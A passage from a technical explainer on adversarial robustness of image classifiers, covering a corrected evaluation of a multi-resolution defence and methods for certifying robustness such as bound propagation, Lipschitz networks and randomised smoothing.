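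The first author confirmed the error by email on 10 December 2024, and Florian Tramèr, the senior author, acknowledged it publicly two days later. The corrected procedure saves the attacked images and then rechecks them. The recheck is useful because every PGD run had passed its own size check. Only a comparison of the final image with the untouched original, which takes one line of code, shows the accumulated change.

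Most of the evaluation's conclusion still held after the correction. The defence's measured accuracy was no longer close to zero, but it was still far lower than Fort and Lakshminarayanan had claimed.

### Fort's reply

In a note responding to the first version of the evaluation, Fort points out that the evaluators had attacked a demonstration model from a public notebook, and that a stronger model uses classifiers on all 54 layers of the ResNet-152. When he ran adaptive attacks on the stronger model within the correct bound, it kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100. He calls this result preliminary.

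An accuracy slightly above 20% is compatible with the corrected 13.6%, because the models differ and Fort's attack may have been weaker. It also supports much of the criticism, since it is less than half of the original 48% and about half of what the best adversarially trained model had at the time. Fort describes the defence as somewhat vulnerable but with "non-trivial" robustness, which fairly describes both figures if no stronger attack lowers them.

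Fort also questions whether every successful attack should count as a failure of the model. In a November 2024 lecture at EPFL, a Swiss university, he showed the audience two images with adversarial perturbations within the 8/255 bound. The model had classified a house as a road and the sea as a mountain. The audience chose from a limited set of classes and, by his account, overwhelmingly agreed with the model.

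If the audience would have recognised the original pictures, this demonstration shows that a perturbation of the usual size can sometimes mislead people too. But CIFAR-100 images are only 32 pixels wide, and many are hard to recognise even without an attack. Fort doesn't report how the audience classified the originals, how many people took part or how he chose the two images. A short list of options also makes agreement more likely, because someone who sees only a grey blur still has to pick one.

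Two images can't show how often this happens. To find out, he would need a random sample of successful attacks, with some viewers seeing the attacked images and others the originals, and each person answering separately. If most attacked images misled people, the measured robust accuracy would seriously understate how well the model agrees with human vision. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated a ceiling of about 90% for CIFAR-10, which suggests a smaller effect and leaves most of the fall to 10.9% unexplained.

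Nobody seems to have published a full adaptive evaluation of the 54-layer model since. Jabary's master's thesis, *Rethinking Adversarial Examples* (2025), independently reproduces the defence. One of his supervisors, Andreas Plesner, first rebuilt the network, and Jabary switched to the original code when it became available. That code contained additions the paper hadn't described, such as shuffling the order of the four resolutions. Shuffling alone made the model less robust, while combining it with noise and light adversarial training gave the best results.

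Jabary concludes that the design is promising, but that robustness at no extra cost is still unattainable without adversarial training. He tested the model against FGSM, PGD and images overlaid with geometric patterns. He used only CIFAR-10 because the model needed graphics cards with at least 80 GB of memory, and few were available. FGSM and PGD can both fail when gradients are masked, so any robustness to them is weaker evidence than the corrected evaluation.

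### Recognisable perturbations as evidence of robustness

Part of the defence's appeal was that attacks on it produced recognisable pictures, whereas attacks on ordinary networks tend to produce what looks like noise. One attack turned a pear into two apples by adding an edge that divided it, and another turned a cloud into a snowy mountain. Taking 400 gradient steps from a plain grey square towards a class gave an image that people could usually identify. Fort and Lakshminarayanan propose that a model whose adversarial perturbations typically make sense to people will also be robust, and call this the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis.

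The idea is plausible because a model that relies on the same features as people should be hard to fool without changing those features. But the attacks that produced the pictures were allowed much larger changes than the robustness claim covers. For the pear and the cloud, each value could change by up to 128/255, 16 times the usual bound. Such an attack shows where the gradient leads far from the original image, and a small perturbation that looks like noise may still exist close to it.

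The design of the input also makes the gradient smoother, whether or not the model is robust. If the 4-pixel copy comes from averaging 8 × 8 blocks, all 64 pixels in a block have the same derivative through that copy, even in a network with random weights. Training still has to supply the recognisable shapes, but ordinary training may be enough. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also attacked seven standard ImageNet classifiers together, writing the perturbation as a sum of patterns at many resolutions. With random noise and shifts during the search, the results again looked like the target classes. None of those classifiers had a defence, so the recognisable images came from the prior in the attack.

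Their comparison of three CIFAR-100 models is even harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Starting from a grey image, the ordinary network produced noise, the best adversarially trained network produced suggestive patterns, and the multi-resolution network produced the clearest pictures. But the network with the clearest pictures was not the most robust. The adaptive attack reduced the multi-resolution defence to 13.6% accuracy, while the adversarially trained network had 42.7% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

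## Proving a minimum cost

A stronger attack may lower the multi-resolution defence's accuracy yet again. But a certificate proves that no adversarial perturbation exists below a stated size, so no future attack can find one.

Evaluators usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and that have a certificate at a given ε. The true robust accuracy is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under attack.

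In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress that a model can be robust without being certifiable, or certifiable without being robust. Adversarial training may make a network hard to fool without providing a way to prove it. A linear classifier always has an exact certificate, m/‖w‖₂ in ℓ2, but the certificate is small when the margin m is small. A certificate also guarantees only that the label stays the same for nearby images, even if that label is wrong, as when the model has mistaken a dog for a car.

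### Why exact answers are hard

An exact verifier takes a model, an image and a budget ε, and returns either a proof that no perturbation within ε changes the label or a perturbation that does. For a ReLU network, this problem is finite because each ReLU is either active, passing its input on unchanged, or inactive, outputting zero. Once the verifier fixes the state of every ReLU, the network is linear, and a standard linear solver can check whether any perturbation within ε that produces those states changes the label. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states.

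*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, but a fast general method for finding one would also solve a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A shortcut that works for every network is therefore unlikely.

Their proof builds a ReLU network out of a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z". The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and computes "not z" as 1 − z. For a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃, it computes

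1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

which is 0 if all three terms are 0, and exactly 1 if at least one of them is 1. The last layer adds up the clauses. With 50 clauses, the output can reach 50 only if some choice of inputs satisfies all of them, so a verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output reaches 50 would also solve the puzzle quickly. (The inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, and a few extra ReLUs rule out those that aren't close to either end.)

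The result also explains why attacks and proofs differ so much in difficulty. One forward pass can confirm that a perturbation works, but we know of no similarly short, general way to check a claim that none exists.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and real networks can be easier to verify. Katz and colleagues verified properties of 45 small networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs. Splitting on every ReLU would give 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Their algorithm postpones each split as long as possible and could ignore many of the ReLUs.

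### Bounding one ReLU layer

Bound propagation avoids most of these cases by replacing the exact set of values a layer can produce with a simpler set that contains it. This gives a valid lower bound on the margin, but the bound may be too low.

Take an image with two pixels, and let a and b be the changes to them, each between −0.1 and 0.1. A made-up network has two ReLUs with inputs

u₁ = 0.1 + a + b and u₂ = 0.1 + a − b

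and the margin is

s = 0.21 + ReLU(u₁) − ReLU(u₂).

The simplest method tracks an interval for each value separately, ignoring how the values depend on each other. Both u₁ and u₂ lie between −0.1 and 0.3, so both ReLUs output between 0 and 0.3. The worst combination is 0 for the first and 0.3 for the second, which gives a margin of −0.09, so the method can't certify the image. But no perturbation produces this combination, because the second ReLU outputs 0.3 only when a = 0.1 and b = −0.1, and then the first outputs 0.1.

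Linear bounds keep it. For inputs between −0.1 and 0.3, the ReLU function lies below the line 0.75(u + 0.1), which joins its two end points, and above any line αu with α between 0 and 1. The margin is lowest when the first ReLU is low and the second is high, so the method uses the lower line for the first and the upper line for the second. With α = 0.75,

s ≥ 0.21 + 0.75u₁ − 0.75(u₂ + 0.1) = 0.135 + 1.5b.

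Since b is at least −0.1, the margin is at least −0.015. This bound is much closer to a proof, but it is still negative. The choice of α matters, because α = 1 gives only −0.04 and α = 0 gives −0.09, which is no better than the interval bound.

Splitting on the second ReLU removes the remaining error, which comes from the upper line. If that ReLU is inactive, it outputs zero and the margin is at least 0.21. If it is active, it outputs u₂. Setting α = 1 for the first ReLU then gives a margin of at least 0.21 + u₁ − u₂ = 0.21 + 2b, which is at least 0.01. The margin is positive in both cases, so no perturbation within 0.1 changes the label.

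| Method | Lower bound on the margin at ε = 0.1 | Largest ε it can certify |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.09 | 0.055 |
| Linear bounds, best α | −0.015 | 0.093 |
| Linear bounds and one split | 0.01 | 0.105 |

The last value is the true minimum, since a = 0.05 and b = −0.105 bring the margin to exactly zero. An evaluator using only intervals would certify about half of this network's real robustness.

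### Branch and bound

Splitting only where the bounds are too loose is called branch and bound. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) also describes Reluplex as branch and bound, with each split producing one problem per state of a ReLU. The verifier discards a case as soon as its lower bound is positive and splits the others further. It reaches an exact answer if given enough time, but in practice it has a time limit, and some images remain undecided.

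The leading tool of this kind is α,β-CROWN, which ranked first among 13 tools in an annual competition held in July 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces its developers' description. The tool propagates linear bounds through the layers on a graphics card and uses gradient ascent to choose their slopes, the α in its name. The β refers to a method for including the conditions created by each split in the bounds. The worked example didn't need this, but after many splits the conditions can rule out most of the remaining perturbations. The tool also adds linear constraints, called cutting planes, that exclude impossible combinations of ReLU states.

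The competition's time limits show how much computation people expect to use. They can total at most six hours for one set of problems, or 3.6 minutes per image for 100 images. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) used an Nvidia H100 graphics card, 14 processor cores and 220 GB of memory for each verification experiment, on images no larger than 64 × 64 pixels.

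### Networks with a known maximum slope

Engineers can avoid the search by designing a network whose output provably changes slowly. Finlay and Oberman's gradient penalties encourage this smoothness near the training images, whereas a Lipschitz bound on the network guarantees it everywhere.

Suppose that a perturbation of length ‖δ‖₂ can move the list of logits by at most L‖δ‖₂, where L is the Lipschitz constant. The label changes when some rival's logit overtakes the top one. If the list moves by a length t, the gap between two of its entries can shrink by at most √2·t, which happens when one falls by t/√2 and the other rises by the same amount. So a perturbation reduces the margin m by at most √2·L‖δ‖₂, and the label can't change as long as

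‖δ‖₂ < m / (√2·L).

With m = 1 and L = 1, the certified radius is 0.71. One forward pass gives m, so the certificate takes no extra computation.

The formula is valid for any network with a known L, but for ordinary networks such as AlexNet, the product of the layers' factors is too large to be useful. A layer's factor is the most that its weight matrix can stretch any vector. Lipschitz-bounded networks keep every factor at 1 by using orthogonal matrices, which preserve every vector's length. ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so L for the whole network is at most 1.

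Brau and colleagues describe three ways to keep the matrices orthogonal. The first adds a penalty during training that pushes them towards orthogonality, but they usually end up not quite orthogonal, which weakens the guarantee. The second uses a formula to turn unconstrained parameters into an orthogonal matrix. The third restricts the training algorithm to orthogonal matrices.

Training also has to produce large margins, since a network with L = 1 may have margins close to zero. One common loss penalises any image whose margin is below √2·L·ε, the amount needed for a certificate at ε. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on a CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of size about 0.07 reduced it to zero. A Lipschitz-bounded network had a certified radius of about 0.24, which with L = 1 corresponds to a margin of only 0.34.

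The certified radius equals the true distance to the decision boundary only if the margin falls at the maximum rate all the way there. If the margin falls more slowly at any point, the true distance is larger. The approach also excludes the attention layers used in transformers, because the slope of those layers has no upper limit. Engineers have built bounded substitutes, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

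### Voting under noise

Randomised smoothing gives a certificate for a model of any design. It turns a base classifier f into a new classifier g, which adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, runs f on each copy and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if f gives the winning label to a share p of all noisy copies, with p above one half, no perturbation shorter than

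R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

changes g's label. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a Gaussian distribution lies. It is 1.28 for p = 0.9 and 2.33 for p = 0.99, so with σ = 0.25 the radius is 0.32 or 0.58.

The proof asks which base classifier would be easiest to attack, given only that it wins a share p at the original image. The answer is a linear one whose boundary is perpendicular to the perturbation. Moving the image a distance ‖δ‖₂ towards that boundary reduces the share to

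Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other base classifier with the same p loses votes no faster than this.

The certificate is therefore exact for a linear classifier. In the 3,072-value example from the start, the boundary was 0.90 away. Noise with σ = 0.25 leaves the image on the correct side with probability Φ(0.90/0.25) = 0.99984, and the formula turns this probability back into 0.90. For a deep network, the radius is the largest provable from p alone, but the true distance may be larger.

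Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the most likely label, then another 100,000 to count how often the network returns that label. From this count they calculate a lower bound on p with 99.9% confidence, which they use in the formula. If the bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains.

This limits the radius even when every vote agrees. After n unanimous votes, the lower bound on p is 0.001^(1/n), which is about 0.99993 for n = 100,000. The radius therefore can't exceed about 3.8σ, or 0.95 with σ = 0.25, even if the label is the same for every input. More votes raise this limit slowly. Reaching 4σ takes about 218,000 unanimous votes, and 5σ takes about 24 million.

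The certificate covers only g, so an operator who certifies g but deploys f alone to save computation has no guarantee. Deploying the vote only approximates g, because the vote uses a finite number of copies. Cohen and colleagues make the system abstain when the vote is close, which keeps the chance of returning a label other than g's below 0.1%. An attacker can then force the system to abstain by choosing a perturbation just inside the certified radius that makes the vote nearly tied.

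Larger σ extends the radius but hides more of the picture. These are the results that Cohen and colleagues obtained on ImageNet with a ResNet-50:

| σ | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

Certifying one image took 110 seconds on a consumer graphics card, while a prediction from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds. At the time, exact methods could handle networks with only about 100,000 activations, so no other certified defence worked on ImageNet.

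Voting is also a smoothness prior. Brau and colleagues point out that Φ⁻¹(p) can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance for any base classifier. This limit comes from averaging over noise, whereas orthogonal layers build it into the network.

### The best certified results

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) achieve the best results from 2025 and 2026 for certificates with no chance of error. Their network combines channels with orthogonal matrices and combines neighbouring pixels by shifting some channels one position sideways, up or down. They prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves all lengths only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift. The table gives accuracy in ℓ2.

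| Dataset | Parameters | ε | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 512 million | 36/255 | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | 36/255 | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

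The CIFAR networks also trained on images from a diffusion model. Without these images, making the CIFAR-10 network four times larger raised its clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered its certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. The two ImageNet rows come from separate networks, each trained for its own ε. Each training pass through the data took the equivalent of 17.8 minutes on one machine with eight H100 cards. Certifying an image takes a single forward pass.

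On CIFAR-10, the loss in clean accuracy has nearly disappeared. The 92.7% clean accuracy is close to the 94% of the adversarially trained network by Bartoldson and colleagues. On ImageNet, the loss is still large. A network certified at ε = 1 classifies 41% of clean images correctly, compared with 88.6% for the ordinary classifier used in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025).

Randomised smoothing certifies many more images at large radii. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-50 base classifier on attacks against the vote and certified 43% of ImageNet images at ε = 1. That is nearly twice LipNeXt's figure, with a model trained seven years earlier. But each certificate takes around 100,000 forward passes instead of one and has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

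More recent smoothing methods put a diffusion model in front of the classifier. Diffusion purification alone gives no certificate, but the theorem applies if the system takes a vote over many noisy copies. The theorem assumes nothing about f, so f can be the denoiser and classifier together. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) finds that the diffusion model misestimates the added noise, which leaves images unlike those the classifier was trained on. The paper reports that training the classifier against these errors gave the highest certified ℓ2 accuracies on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

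For ℓ∞ perturbations, researchers still work with much smaller networks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) follows the usual practice of training a seven-layer convolutional network and verifying it with α,β-CROWN, at radii of 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 1/255 on Tiny-ImageNet.

An ℓ2 certificate also implies a weaker one in ℓ∞. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the usual ℓ∞ limit, gives an ℓ2 length of 1.74. Salman and colleagues certified 24% of images at 1.75, so their result also guarantees 24% accuracy at that ℓ∞ limit, with the same small chance of error per image. LipNeXt's certified accuracy of 55.8% at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255 holds in ℓ∞ only up to about 1.9/255. Methods designed for ℓ∞ may certify more. Under AutoAttack, the best adversarially trained network keeps about 74% accuracy at 8/255, 50 points above the 24% guarantee.

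### Why proofs and attacks disagree

That 50-point gap compares different models. Explaining a gap requires both the lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy for the same network. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports both in ℓ2, using PGD for the upper bound. On most of the networks trained to have small Lipschitz constants, its verifier with branch and bound certified nearly every image that survived PGD. The true robust accuracy of these networks is therefore known almost exactly, and PGD missed very few of the images that had adversarial perturbations.

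Verification results can be further off for networks without such training. On two small CIFAR-10 networks with adversarial training, the new verifier certified more than three times as many images as β-CROWN and BICCOS, two earlier methods that are now part of α,β-CROWN. The networks hadn't changed, so anyone who had used the earlier figures to measure robustness would have badly underrated both networks.

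Loose bounds probably account for much of the gap in larger networks too. In the two-pixel example, a single layer halved the interval certificate, and in a deep network the errors carry over from each layer to the next. A low certified accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks robustness, unless an attack reduces the model's accuracy to nearly that level.

Weak attacks can also widen the gap, particularly for smoothed classifiers. Cohen and colleagues suggested attacking the vote by maximising the average loss over noisy copies, but this proved ineffective. Salman and colleagues instead average the probability of the correct class over the copies and take the loss of that average. Suppose this probability is 0.9 on one noisy copy and 0.01 on another. Under the average loss, a given fall in probability counts 90 times as much on the second copy, which the model already gets wrong.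 Under the loss of the average, it counts equally on both, so the attack puts more weight on copies that the model still classifies correctly. Salman and colleagues averaged over as many as 128 copies per step and found that using more made little difference.

A proof about one model and an attack on another can show which is more robust. Cohen and colleagues ran DeepFool on an ordinary network with the same design as the base classifier in their smoothed model. The network's accuracy under attack was well below the smoothed model's certified accuracy. A stronger attack could only lower the network's accuracy further, so gradient masking can't explain the smoothed model's lead, as it could if both accuracies came from attacks.

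### Norms and rounding errors

A certificate covers only the perturbations in its definition. LipNeXt's highest figure, 81.7% on CIFAR-10, is for an ℓ2 size of 36/255. A perturbation of that size could change one value by 36 brightness steps, but spread evenly over the image it would change each value by only 0.65 of a step. On a 224 × 224 image, an ℓ2 size of 1 spread evenly would change each value by only 0.66 of a step. The low-frequency perturbations that Kassis and colleagues limited by appearance can easily exceed these bounds, as can the change from taking a photograph at a slightly different angle.

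The proofs also assume exact numbers, but computers round. Brau and colleagues note that a common method of estimating a layer's stretching factor approaches the true value from below. If it stops at 1.6 when the true factor is 2, every certificate is 25% too large. Another method approaches the true value from above, so it is safe to stop early. LipNeXt trains in low precision to save computation, so its guarantee depends on how close its matrices stay to orthogonal after rounding.

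Such errors can make a certificate worthless. Tobler and colleagues found exploitable faults in the published code of GloRo, a well-known method for training Lipschitz-bounded networks. In one demonstration, a model had certificates for 98.42% of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 size of 1.58, yet by Brau and colleagues' account an even larger share had adversarial perturbations within that size. Attacks are therefore a useful check on certificates, since one success inside the certified radius proves that something is wrong. This check can be inconclusive near the decision boundary, where two programs can round the same output differently. The 2026 verification competition accepted counterexamples that fell short by no more than 0.0001 in the output, but didn't use them to penalise a tool that had claimed a proof.

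Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier and proved the program itself correct in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025). Their fully connected CIFAR-10 network reached 57.7% accuracy, about 30 points below the most advanced Lipschitz-bounded networks. They suspect that such simple networks can't be both accurate and certifiably robust on CIFAR-10.
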